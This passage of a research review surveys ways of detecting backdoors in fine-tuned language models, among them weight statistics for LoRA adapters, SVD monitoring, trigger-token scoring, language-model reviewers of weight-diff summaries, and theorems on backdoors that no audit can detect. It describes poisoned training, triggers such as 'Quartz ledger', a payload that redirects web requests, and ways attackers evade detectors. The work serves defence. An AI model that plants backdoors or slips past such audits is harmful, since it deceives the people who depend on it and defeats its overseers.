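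The same statistic was not much better than guessing on a Qwen model with seven billion weights. The table shows the AUC of four of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried.

| Statistic | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in size across matrices | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Average size | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Average size, feed-forward matrices only | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
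| Average entropy, feed-forward matrices only | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Adapters tested (clean, poisoned) | 4, 30 | 4, 19 | 3, 3 |

The random seed, which sets the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples, caused the failure. On the smaller Qwen model, poisoning shifted the main statistic by about four times the normal variation among clean adapters, but on the larger one the shift was only a quarter of that variation. Adapters with the same seed had similar values whether or not they were poisoned.

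The comparison is slightly unfair to the detector, because some of the larger model's adapters were trained on only three poisoned examples and their backdoors worked just 6% of the time, which left little to detect. But with 15 poisoned examples the backdoor worked 96% of the time, and the main statistic still had the same average as for clean adapters. The detector therefore did fail on this model, but Lelle tested no others of that size, so weight statistics may not fail on all of them.

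The perfect scores on Llama are weak evidence. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would still separate three clean adapters from three poisoned ones, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Lelle tried 19 statistics, and many of them measure nearly the same thing.

Thresholds also failed to transfer between ranks, even on the 1.5-billion-weight model where the statistic worked best. These are the values of the main statistic, in units of 10⁻⁴:

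| Adapter rank | Clean | Poisoned | Flagged by the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 | None |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 | All the poisoned ones |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 | All, including the clean ones |

At each rank the clean and poisoned groups don't overlap, so an auditor could read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a threshold for that rank. Other differences are harder to correct for. Lelle's clean adapters at a given rank were trained on the same task and data for the same number of steps, and differed only in their seeds. An honest developer who trained for longer or on different data could easily produce an adapter more than 1% outside the range of Lelle's. Lelle acknowledges that more varied clean adapters might raise the threshold and let some poisoned ones through.

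### Do backdoors concentrate in a few directions?

Lelle concludes that the results "decisively" reject the idea behind the spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Several measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64 on the smaller Qwen model. The poisoned adapters differed from the clean ones mostly in the size of their changes.

That conclusion is too strong. The entropy of the feed-forward changes had an AUC of 0.92 in the same test and was lower in poisoned adapters, which is what concentration would produce. The two studies also differ in that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues changed only attention matrices in one layer, while Lelle's adapters could change both attention and feed-forward matrices in all 28 layers. On the smaller Qwen model, poisoning increased the size of the feed-forward changes by 1.9% to 2.9%, but that of the attention changes by only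 0.4% to 1.4%. A detector that examines only attention matrices would miss the largest differences in such an adapter.

A large change doesn't necessarily show where the backdoor operates, either. Lelle ran a poisoned adapter and replaced the output of one type of matrix in a few neighbouring layers with the output from a clean adapter. The matrices that had grown most were not the most important. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix, which had grown less than the other two, cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%.

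### Testing behaviour instead

Lelle also built a dynamic detector, which puts various short phrases in front of known attacks and measures how often the adapter classifies them as harmless. Its two scores are the average rate over all the phrases and the gap between the most effective phrase's rate and that average. The gap is large if one phrase works far better than the rest.

With 20 phrases that included similar citations but not the trigger itself, each score separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. Without any similar citations, the two scores caught 25 and 26 of the 30. The weight statistic caught all the adapters they missed, so the two methods complemented each other on this model.

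The behavioural detector transferred to other models better than the weight statistic did. With thresholds from the smaller Qwen model, it flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on the larger one and all three on Llama, and passed the one clean adapter tested on each. The evidence that it avoids false alarms is weaker. A later experiment on the smaller Qwen model used a longer list of phrases, which gives a clean adapter more chances to react to one of them, and a clean adapter had a gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025.

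The main weakness is that the result depends on which phrases are on the list. Lelle trained three more adapters with a trigger made of common words, and when the list contained nothing similar, the gap did not distinguish them from a clean adapter. Even an auditor who knew the training phrase would not always know what to test. The smaller Qwen model learned to react to the abbreviation "RFC", which names the series of internet standards, while Llama, trained on the same poisoned examples, learned to react to the word "per" at the start of the citation. The two most strongly affected Llama adapters also let through 85% and 90% of attacks that began with a nonsense phrase whose first word was "perfunctory".

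## Can the trigger or the hidden behaviour be read from the weights?

A classifier trained on weight statistics can label a model as probably backdoored, but the auditor still doesn't know which phrase to block or what the model would do on seeing it. Several recent methods try to identify both from the weight difference, ΔW. A backdoored model has to recognise its trigger in the prompt and produce its payload in its answer, so the trigger may leave traces in the matrices that read the running vector, and the payload in those that write to it.

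### The main directions of a weight change

Each singular value of a matrix belongs to a pair of directions, one for the input and one for the output. ΔW is the sum of these parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to the input's component along its direction v and adds a multiple of its direction u to the output. For example, the change with rows (0, 6) and (0, 0) has a single part, which multiplies the input's second coordinate by 6 and adds the result to the output's first coordinate. It turns the input (0, 1) into (6, 0) and the input (1, 0) into (0, 0).

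Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, argue that the strongest directions of the weight change ΔW correspond to behaviour the model learned in fine-tuning. They prove this for a simple case in which training repeats one input v. Each step then changes the matrix by a column vector times vᵀ. The sum of these changes is also a single column vector times vᵀ, so ΔW has rank one. A fixed trigger that recurs in hundreds of training examples comes close to this case.

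The first step of their method is static. In every layer, it computes ΔW for the two matrices that write to the running vector, which are the last matrix in the attention mechanism and the last in the feed-forward network. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each ΔW, or 40 per layer. Each direction is a list of thousands of numbers, and the files contain no record of which behaviour it belongs to.

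The second step, monitoring, requires running the suspect model. Zhong and Raghunathan gave it about 50,000 ordinary conversations and recorded the lowest and highest alignment between the running vector and each direction. They then flagged any later input that fell outside the range for at least one direction. For each direction, an ordinary new text has about a 1/n chance of falling above the range set by n earlier texts and the same chance of falling below it, so with t directions the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. With 1,160 directions and 45,000 texts, this limit is about 5%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because the same unusual texts set the range for many directions.

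The team tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight of them, monitoring flagged between 93% and 100% of the conversations that contained the trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan blame the trigger words in that model, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations too. When they repeated the test with rarer words, the rate only rose to 70%, so this can't be the whole explanation. (Other papers still quote lower figures from an earlier version, whose fully fine-tuned models often wrote incoherent text.)

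To find out what the directions mean, the team ran Qwen 2.5, OLMo and Llama on a million conversations. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten conversations with the highest alignment and the ten with the lowest. In Qwen, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in OLMo and Llama. The team then gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would fit. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The directions therefore reflect real differences in behaviour, but the team needed the conversations to identify them. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that this kind of audit will not find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains its trigger.

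The method also depends on having the base model's weights to subtract. When the team took the directions from the suspect model's weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, a post about the work, calls the approach coarse-grained because it assumes that singular vectors are the right units and can't separate features that share a direction.

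### Which token does the change react to?

An auditor can identify a trigger without running the suspect model by testing every token in the vocabulary against the weight change ΔW. The embedding table is the easiest place to start. Khilar describes a 2022 method, Fine-mixing, that measures how far fine-tuning moved each token's vector and divides this by the logarithm of the token's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words below 0.1. The comparison takes almost no computation, but it finds nothing if fine-tuning did not change the embedding table. Khilar's own method is for that harder case, where only the layers can contain a trace of the trigger.

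Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often included a wrong suggestion, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the model learned to give the right answer anyway. In the backdoored version, putting "Quartz ledger:" before the question made the model agree with the suggestion. The tokenizer splits this trigger into four tokens: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

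Let x be a token's running vector when it reaches a given layer. Khilar measures x on the trusted base model. The token's raw score is the length of ΔW·x, averaged over the matrices that read the running vector at that point. If the fine-tune made the layer react differently to "ledger", ΔW·x should be unusually long for that token.

The raw score alone is unreliable. Every fine-tune of a base model tends to amplify the same directions, and tokens that lie along them always score high, hence the correlation of 0.78 between two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal score. The method takes at least five clean fine-tunes, computes the raw scores for the difference between every two of them, and calculates each token's average μ and standard deviation s. The final score is

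z = (raw score − μ) / s.

With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Raw score in the suspect | Average in clean models | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| capital | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| ledger | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 7.5 |

The raw score puts "ledger" last and z puts it first.

The method computes z separately for the attention mechanism and the feed-forward network in five of the early layers, and keeps each token's highest value. It then drops punctuation, numbers and fragments of fewer than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring remaining token. For the "Quartz ledger" model, it returned "ledger", which ranked first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor can then test likely phrases containing this word, but that requires running the model.

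In one comparison, the standardised score found the trigger in all three models and the raw score in none. The raw score did better in an earlier round of tests, finding the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models, but in none of the six GPT-2 and Pythia models. The standardised score found the trigger in at least some layers of all of these families. Using the token's running vector as x led to the right word in all twelve test models, while using its plain embedding did so in eight.

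### How far the 14 out of 14 goes

Khilar wrote down the rule and then applied it unchanged to new backdoors. It ranked an exact trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Eight were SmolLM2 models, with four triggers and two training runs per trigger, and six were GPT-2 models, with two triggers and three runs per trigger. The 14 models therefore cover only six different triggers. The rule also succeeded on six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar excludes them from the count because their clean counterparts answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

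All of these models have fewer than 0.5 billion weights and share one synthetic task and one payload. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of their training examples. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th. The method discards digits and very short words, so it cannot find a trigger made of them.

A word may also rank high only because it appeared often in the fine-tuning data. Khilar also trained every model on decoys, which are phrases that share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger", the decoys included "Basalt ledger" and "Quartz tally", so "ledger" also occurred in harmless examples. In an early experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol", the word "protocol" ranked 18,686th by raw score in an ordinary clean fine-tune, 107th in an honest twin of the backdoored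 model, and between first and fifth in the backdoored models. The backdoor raised the word's rank, but most of the rise also occurred in the honest twin. If a company fine-tunes a model on documents about one product, the product's name will probably rank high.

The same score can serve as a detector that flags a model if its highest z exceeds any seen in clean models. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the reference fine-tunes. Rescaling each model's ΔW to a typical size removed both false alarms. With only six clean models tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence), so the rate for models from unknown suppliers is an open question.

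Khilar also tested whether the weights that reveal the trigger are the ones that make the backdoor work. After Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Conversely, the trigger was still the top-scoring token in a Qwen model that had lost its backdoor in later training. The score therefore detects a trace of the training, not the mechanism of the backdoor. An auditor can use a hit to identify the word that had a special role in fine-tuning, but resetting the layers where the trace appeared would not make the model safe.

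A recovered word is still useful. Across six different triggers, deleting the word from incoming prompts cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 5% on average. In another of Khilar's experiments, a round of further training on clean data left the success rate at 99%.

An attacker who knew the statistic defeated it at no measured cost to the backdoor or to the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Comparing an update with its purpose

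Bulut looks for the payload instead of the trigger. A team has ordered a fine-tuned version of a model, which Bulut calls an update, and has a brief of a few sentences describing what the update should change. The team wants to know whether the update does anything else that affects security.

Bulut's models are versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, that write code for web requests. In the main backdoor, the trigger makes this code contact a different address. A request to billing.northwind.test, for example, goes to billing.northwind.invalid. (Nobody can register either name.)

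A script turns ΔW into one page of text with two tables of 40 rows. It works roughly as follows:

1. For every matrix that writes to the running vector, the script finds the strongest output directions of ΔW, as Zhong and Raghunathan do. It also takes the individual neurons whose output weights changed most.
2. It compares each direction with the rows of the final matrix to see which tokens lie along it. The first table lists the 40 most notable tokens.
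3. It compares the old and new versions of the last feed-forward network on the 115 different tokens in the answers to six example tasks. The second table lists the tokens that the new weights raise most in each case.
4. Next to each row, it notes how many clean fine-tunes show the same thing.

The page for one backdoored update lists five spellings of "invalid" in the row for the token "test". None of 22 clean fine-tunes raises that word there. Anyone who knows that the addresses in the tasks end in "test" can work out what the update does. The row's outlier score would not have revealed it, because 9.9 is within the range of 5.8 to 14.2 scored by the most unusual rows of the clean fine-tunes. The page can't show the trigger, because the trigger is a phrase and the script processes one token at a time.

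A language model, GPT-6 Astra, then reads the page together with the brief and the example tasks. It lists up to three findings and estimates the probability that the update contains a security-relevant change outside the brief. Bulut counts an update as flagged if that probability is above 50%.

The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates, which puts the false positive rate for updates like these below 4.1% with 95% confidence. It did worse when poison was rarer, catching 15 of 16 updates when 22% of the training examples were poisoned and 11 of 16 when 4% were. Six of the seven pages it got wrong contained the word "invalid", usually in only one or two rows.

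Bulut also checked that the reviewer's verdicts depended on the rows that showed the redirect. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 updates after he removed those rows, and 41 after he removed the same number of other rows.

### Why the intended change matters

A company moving its services to a new domain might order the same change that an attacker would make. The weights could be identical in both cases, so a detector that sees only the weights must give the same verdict on both and will be wrong about one. Bulut tested this by giving the reviewer the same 47 pages with different briefs. The reviewer flagged one update when the brief allowed the redirect to "invalid", and 42 when it allowed a redirect to some other domain.

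The reviewer also has to distinguish hidden rules that matter from harmless ones. In sixteen updates, a trigger switched on a harmless rule, such as renaming a variable. The reviewer flagged none of these updates, although a token from the rule appeared on 12 of the pages.

All this assumes that the brief is right. A vague brief would help an attacker, because the reviewer could mistake a malicious change for a requested one. The test briefs were also unusually helpful, since the standard one states that the update should not change where requests go, and the main backdoor redirects them.

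Other kinds of backdoor were harder to find:

| Hidden change | Updates flagged |
|---|---|
| Sends requests to "invalid" (main test) | 40 of 47 |
| Sends requests to "localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Sends requests to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Adds a second request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| Changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

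Bulut designed the page while looking at known examples of the first kind. It works best when the payload replaces one whole token with another at a place that the example tasks cover. The last row of the table is the closest to a real audit, where someone else chooses the backdoor, and the method caught almost nothing there. One of those two changes disabled an error check, and the reviewer missed it in all eight updates.

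### A simple script and a cheap test

The page accounts for most of the method's accuracy, more than the language model that reads it. Bulut wrote a short script that reads the same page and flags it if a row for part of a web address strongly raises a word that the example answers don't contain. The script and the language model each caught 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, but the script flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones and the language model flagged 7. Across a wider set of tests, the average of the accuracy on bad cases and the accuracy on good cases was 92.8% for the language model and 88.8% for the script, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

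One advantage of the language model is that nobody has to set a threshold for each new model. In a small trial on Gemma 3 1B, using the same prompt as before, it flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. The script, with its old threshold, flagged 17 of the 27 clean ones. A simpler rule, which looks only at the highest outlier score, made no mistakes in that trial, but it had caught none of the backdoored updates on the smaller model. Results also depend on which language model does the checking. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, while an open-weight Qwen model with 27 billion weights flagged nothing.

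Bulut then compared the whole static method with a dynamic test that needs only twelve model runs. The test runs the base model and the update on each of the six example tasks, with the correct answers included. A script lists the tokens that the update made at least twice as likely at some point in an answer, and the same language model reviews the list.

| Updates | Flagged from the weights | Flagged after running the model |
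|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers fine-tuned | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

None of the six tasks contained the trigger. Without it, the updated model still writes "test", but the probability of "invalid" at that point rises slightly from near zero, and the comparison detects the rise. A test without the trigger can therefore miss a backdoor if it checks only the finished answers, but is much less likely to if it compares probabilities. Chance could explain the gap on full fine-tunes (46 against 40) but not the gap on adapters. Bulut did not design the backdoors to resist this test, so the test might do worse against an attacker who did.

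The static method failed on these adapters because they changed only the attention matrices, so the last feed-forward network was the same as in the base model and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for seven of the 48 adapters, but the reviewer flagged none of the seven. Other work suggests that adapters can be read in principle. Khilar reports that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that poisoning moved the payload's token from an average rank of 21 to about 5 on the output side of attention. Bulut mentions a scanner from the security firm CrowdStrike that compares each direction an adapter writes with the vocabulary, then runs the models it flags to search for the trigger.

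### Can a language model read the numbers themselves?

Bulut's reviewer sees only words that a script has extracted. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the raw weights. In one experiment, the networks had learned to play simplified versions of four classic computer games on a 10 × 10 grid. Astra read the 17,253 weights of one network without tools and identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence.

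Two responses to this result suggest that the task is easier than it looks. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the network's inputs correspond to squares of the grid and carry labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". Three lines of code that measure the size of the first layer's weights produce a map of the squares the network attends to, and a person could recognise most of the games from these maps. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got a much smaller model to repeat one of the examples. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, credits the team with releasing complete logs but finds its eight experiments very uneven, with some covering thousands of trials and others resting on three or four correct answers.

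The experiment closest to an audit tested whether Astra could tell two fine-tuned models apart. Bulut reports that Takehi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M once to flatter the user by agreeing and once to be honest, then asked Astra which was which. Astra could not tell from the weights alone in four attempts, but it succeeded when it also had attention patterns recorded while the models ran. Gemma 3 270M has more than 15,000 times as many weights as the game network, so a language model could not read them all one by one and would have to rely on samples or calculations.

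In a pilot before the main study, Bulut let a language model write its own analysis code for fine-tunes of the same Gemma model. Given one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, it picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it was given a single fine-tune, it flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored ones and none of 21 clean ones. It had often detected the changed output, but did not report a backdoor unless it had found a trigger. Auditors seldom have a clean version to compare with, so the single-model result is the relevant one. In the main study, the question was whether the update did something outside its brief, which can be answered without finding a trigger. The changed question and the prepared page probably each explain part of the improvement.

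Only one such test has used larger models, and its auditors could run the models as well as read their weights. Bulut reports that Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors in models with 8 to 31 billion weights by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 edited models and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited models, Opus flagged two. Astra flagged one but gave no verdict on the other 102, so its single false positive is weak evidence of a low false positive rate. Bulut also cites an experiment on small clinical prediction networks in which Astra, with a calculator, found planted relationships equally well from the networks' predictions and from their weights.

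Another approach is to train a language model to read weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a version of Qwen 2.5 3B that receives the weights of a tiny transformer and a question about it. The model was first trained to work out what the transformer computes. Its accuracy stalled at 45% for a time because it was guessing from the inputs without using the weight matrices. It reached 99% after training in stages, with the calculation split into small steps. The transformer changed at every training step, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

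Detecting backdoors was harder. Bulut reports that, in the best setting, the weight reader caught 94% of the backdoored transformers but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. These networks had only about 2,000 weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that the success of a specialist model, trained to read weights and helped by ordinary code, is not evidence that a general-purpose model can do the same unaided.

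In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train fine-tuned models to describe their own weight changes in plain language. This is a dynamic method, because the suspect model has to be run to produce the description. It may be good at summarising what a fine-tune was about, but Khilar reports that it recovered the trigger in 0 of 100 cases.

### What each method needs

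All the methods in the table start from a known base model. They differ in how many other models the auditor has to obtain or train and in what the auditor learns.

| Method | Clean fine-tunes | Backdoored examples | Runs the suspect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and Raghunathan, directions only | None | None | No | Directions without labels |
| Zhong and Raghunathan, monitoring | None | None | Yes | Suspicious inputs |
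| Khilar | 6 | None | No | One token of the trigger |
| Bulut, from the weights | 52 | None | No | A description of the change and a verdict |
| Bulut, from running the model | 31 | None | Yes | A description of the change and a verdict |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 adapters | 100 adapters | No | A label |

Bulut's method also needs a brief and example tasks with answers. It isn't trained on backdoored models, but Bulut used some to design the page, and designing one for other kinds of payload would probably require them too.

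Clean fine-tunes of a small model are quick to make. Bulut produced and checked 1,520 updates in 38.5 hours on one workstation, about a minute and a half each, so the 52 references would take about 80 minutes. Fine-tuning all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model 52 times takes much more computation. Khilar's method is more practical at that size because it needs only six fine-tunes, though nobody has shown that it works there.

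How the references were made may matter more than their number. Khilar's clean fine-tunes did not have to share the suspect's task, but a different learning rate caused false alarms until the scores were rescaled. Bulut used only references trained on the same kind of tasks and with the same settings as the updates. Suppliers rarely reveal their settings, so an auditor should expect a false-alarm rate above Bulut's 2.2% until someone has measured it on fine-tunes from several unrelated developers.

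## What does theory say can and cannot be detected?

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. Better detectors can miss fewer, but for some kinds of network, there are proofs that an attacker who chooses the weights can hide a backdoor that no practical audit of those weights will find. These proofs do not cover an attacker who can only add examples to the training data. Other results do, but they are less useful to an auditor than they first appear.

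### Reading weights compared with reading code

A reviewer can read the condition that triggers a backdoor in a chat template. Program code can generally be inspected in a similar way, because variables have names, branches show where behaviour depends on the input, and a specification often states what the program should do. A static analyser can follow a value from one named place to another and warn, for example, that text typed by a visitor reaches a database command unchecked.

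A file of weights has no meaningful variable names and no branches to read. The condition "the letter mentions a violet harbour" may be spread over thousands of numbers that also help process other text. A language model also has no full specification, because developers teach it mostly by example. If a static method needs a specification, somebody has to write one, as with the brief in Bulut's tests.

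In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, including whether they respond to a secret trigger. Both proofs rely on programs that can use unlimited time and memory. A language model with a fixed context window accepts only finitely many prompts and does a limited amount of arithmetic on each, so an auditor could in principle try them all. The theorems therefore don't apply to a single fixed network, but they do apply if software runs the model in a loop with unlimited storage, because the whole system is then a general program.

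Trying every prompt is possible only in principle. The Apertus vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows about 1.5 × 10⁵¹ prompts of just ten tokens. Formal verifiers avoid this by proving statements about whole regions of inputs. Many handle ReLU networks, in which each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any one pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network is a linear function, which a computer can check quickly. But 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

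Verifiers can rule out many patterns at once, but not always enough. In 2017 researchers proved that deciding whether any input in a given region produces a given kind of output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known method for NP-complete problems is fast in every case. Their verifier took hours to check some properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons and five inputs.

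Later tools can handle much larger networks if the question is narrow. A 2022 competition for verifiers included the task of checking whether small changes to particular pictures could change the answer of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A language model with seven billion weights is about 50 times as large, and a backdoor audit would have to cover every possible text rather than slight variations of one picture. The auditor would also have to express the forbidden behaviour as a formula, and nobody knows how to do that for behaviour such as recommending payment of a claim that has no merit.

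### No efficient auditor, or no auditor at all

Theorems about undetectable backdoors use a test in which an auditor receives a model, equally likely to come from an honest process or a backdoored one, and guesses which process produced it. The auditor's advantage is twice the success rate, minus one, so it is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for always being right.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every auditor limited to a feasible amount of computation has an advantage close to 0. The weights may contain evidence of the backdoor, but extracting it would take too long. Proofs of computational undetectability rely on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even an auditor with unlimited computation has an advantage close to 0, because the weights contain almost no evidence.

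Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved computational limits on detection in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. One result applies to classifiers from any training procedure. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), an attacker can add a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect by sending inputs and reading outputs. An auditor with the weights might notice the addition, because the construction is not designed to hide it, but could not feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model behaves differently from the original.

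Their other main result is about auditors who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the output layer. For neurons that compute cosines, the theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Post-quantum cryptography relies on similar assumptions. A version for ReLU neurons assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random-looking data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. Under these assumptions, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, including any test based on singular values.

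The attacker in this second result runs the agreed training on the agreed data and cheats only in the choice of random numbers. Replaying the training with those numbers would reproduce the model without revealing the cheating. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, or that the developer prove it drew them correctly.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends computational undetectability to image classifiers that have already been trained, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attacker changes only the fully connected layers at the end. The paper proves that if sparse PCA is computationally hard and the original classifier is rarely close to a tie between two answers, an efficient auditor's advantage over guessing shrinks towards 0 as those layers get wider.

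In this theorem, the auditor must distinguish the backdoored model from a clean copy with random noise added to its weights, not from an ordinary trained model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a noisy copy with the same behaviour is still clean. A detector that passes all clean models must pass the noisy copy, so it will pass the backdoored model about as often. The argument holds when the auditor has only the suspect file. Someone with a hash of the original could tell that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was harmless.

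The theorem gives no guarantee for layers of a particular width, and the clean and backdoored models in the experiments were not indistinguishable. For a ResNet-18 network that reads house numbers, the noisy clean copies averaged 94.3% accuracy and the backdoored models 85.2%. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told them apart by testing their accuracy. The vision transformers lost less than 1.5 points. Three published detectors, which look for triggers by running the model, had an average advantage of only 0.12 across all the networks.

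Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved the stronger, statistical kind of result. Their networks can have many layers but must meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that turns n numbers into a much smaller number, m, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances between inputs too much.
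- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

By the theorem, the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored processes is at most √(m/n), up to constants and logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two processes, and no auditor's advantage can exceed it. With n = 1,000,000 and m = 100, the formula gives 0.01 if those factors are ignored, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power would guess right at most about 50.5% of the time.

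This backdoor lets the trainer make a large change to any input while barely changing the output, rather than responding to a trigger phrase. An auditor with unlimited time could find such a change by trying every possibility, but honestly trained networks of this type allow such changes too. The difference is whether the trainer knows one, and an auditor can learn almost nothing about that from the weights. The theorem needs a cryptographic assumption only for its other claim, that nobody else can feasibly find a change nearly as effective.

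Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions, since training normally changes the embedding table. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers some language models and assumes an auditor who can see the full architecture and weights. But it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far from practical. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that even the models without backdoors in that work must contain scrambled programs. These theorems neither show nor rule out that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a standard language model.

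### When learning helps the defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to judge whether one particular input is a trigger. They define a game:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and a function f from a known class, such as all the yes-or-no functions that a certain network design can compute.
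2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a second function, f*, from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and says which.

The defender's chances depend on the class's VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the rules in the class can produce every combination of yes and no answers. For example, rules that return yes for every number above a threshold t, and no otherwise, have a VC dimension of 1. They can return either answer for a single number, but no such rule returns yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger.

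With unlimited computing time, the best defender wins with a probability between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. Where either formula gives less than one half, that bound is one half. For a class with d = 100, the best defender wins between 85% and 99.5% of the time if the attacker may change one input in 10,000 (ε = 0.0001). If the attacker may change one input in 100 (ε = 0.01), no defender can guarantee winning more than 50.5% of the time.

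A small ε helps the defender because the attacker must then choose an unusual function, with an exception in an otherwise normal pattern. In the first case, the defender runs the given function on 2,000 random inputs and learns a new function from the answers alone. There is at least an 80% chance that the attacker changed none of those inputs. The defender repeats this many times and raises the alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the given function on the suspicious input.

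Large networks have an enormous VC dimension. If it were a billion, the lower bound would exceed chance only for backdoors that changed fewer than one input in 30 billion. The general method also takes exponential time. An efficient defence exists for any class that is efficiently learnable, but Christiano and colleagues prove that none exists for the class of all logical circuits of moderate size, assuming one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation.

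Decision trees can be defended without learning. A decision tree applies a chain of yes-or-no tests to the input and ends at a leaf that gives the answer. An exception for a very rare input needs a long chain. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and inputs made of random yes-or-no values, a defender can flag any input whose chain involves more than 16 different tests. This flags at most 1% of ordinary inputs and catches at least 99% of triggers, provided that the backdoor changes the answer for fewer than one input in ten billion.

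This is the closest of these defences to static analysis of code, because it examines how the function computes its output. Similar checks can fail for logical formulas. Christiano and colleagues describe a backdoored formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, yet each part of it receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so a search for rare patterns would not find the backdoor.

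In a static audit, unlike in this game, the defender has no suspicious input to examine, and a real attacker chooses the trigger instead of drawing it at random. If the game let the attacker choose the trigger, defence would be impossible in general, because the attacker could swap the roles of f and f* and the defender could not tell which was the original.

### Can poisoning hide a backdoor cryptographically?

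Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who can only poison data cannot achieve one form of cryptographic protection. The argument is about the trigger rule, which determines whether the backdoor responds to an input. The rule may be a fixed phrase or something broader, such as a writing style. The argument goes as follows:

1. Information about the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of the examples, which show where the payload belongs.
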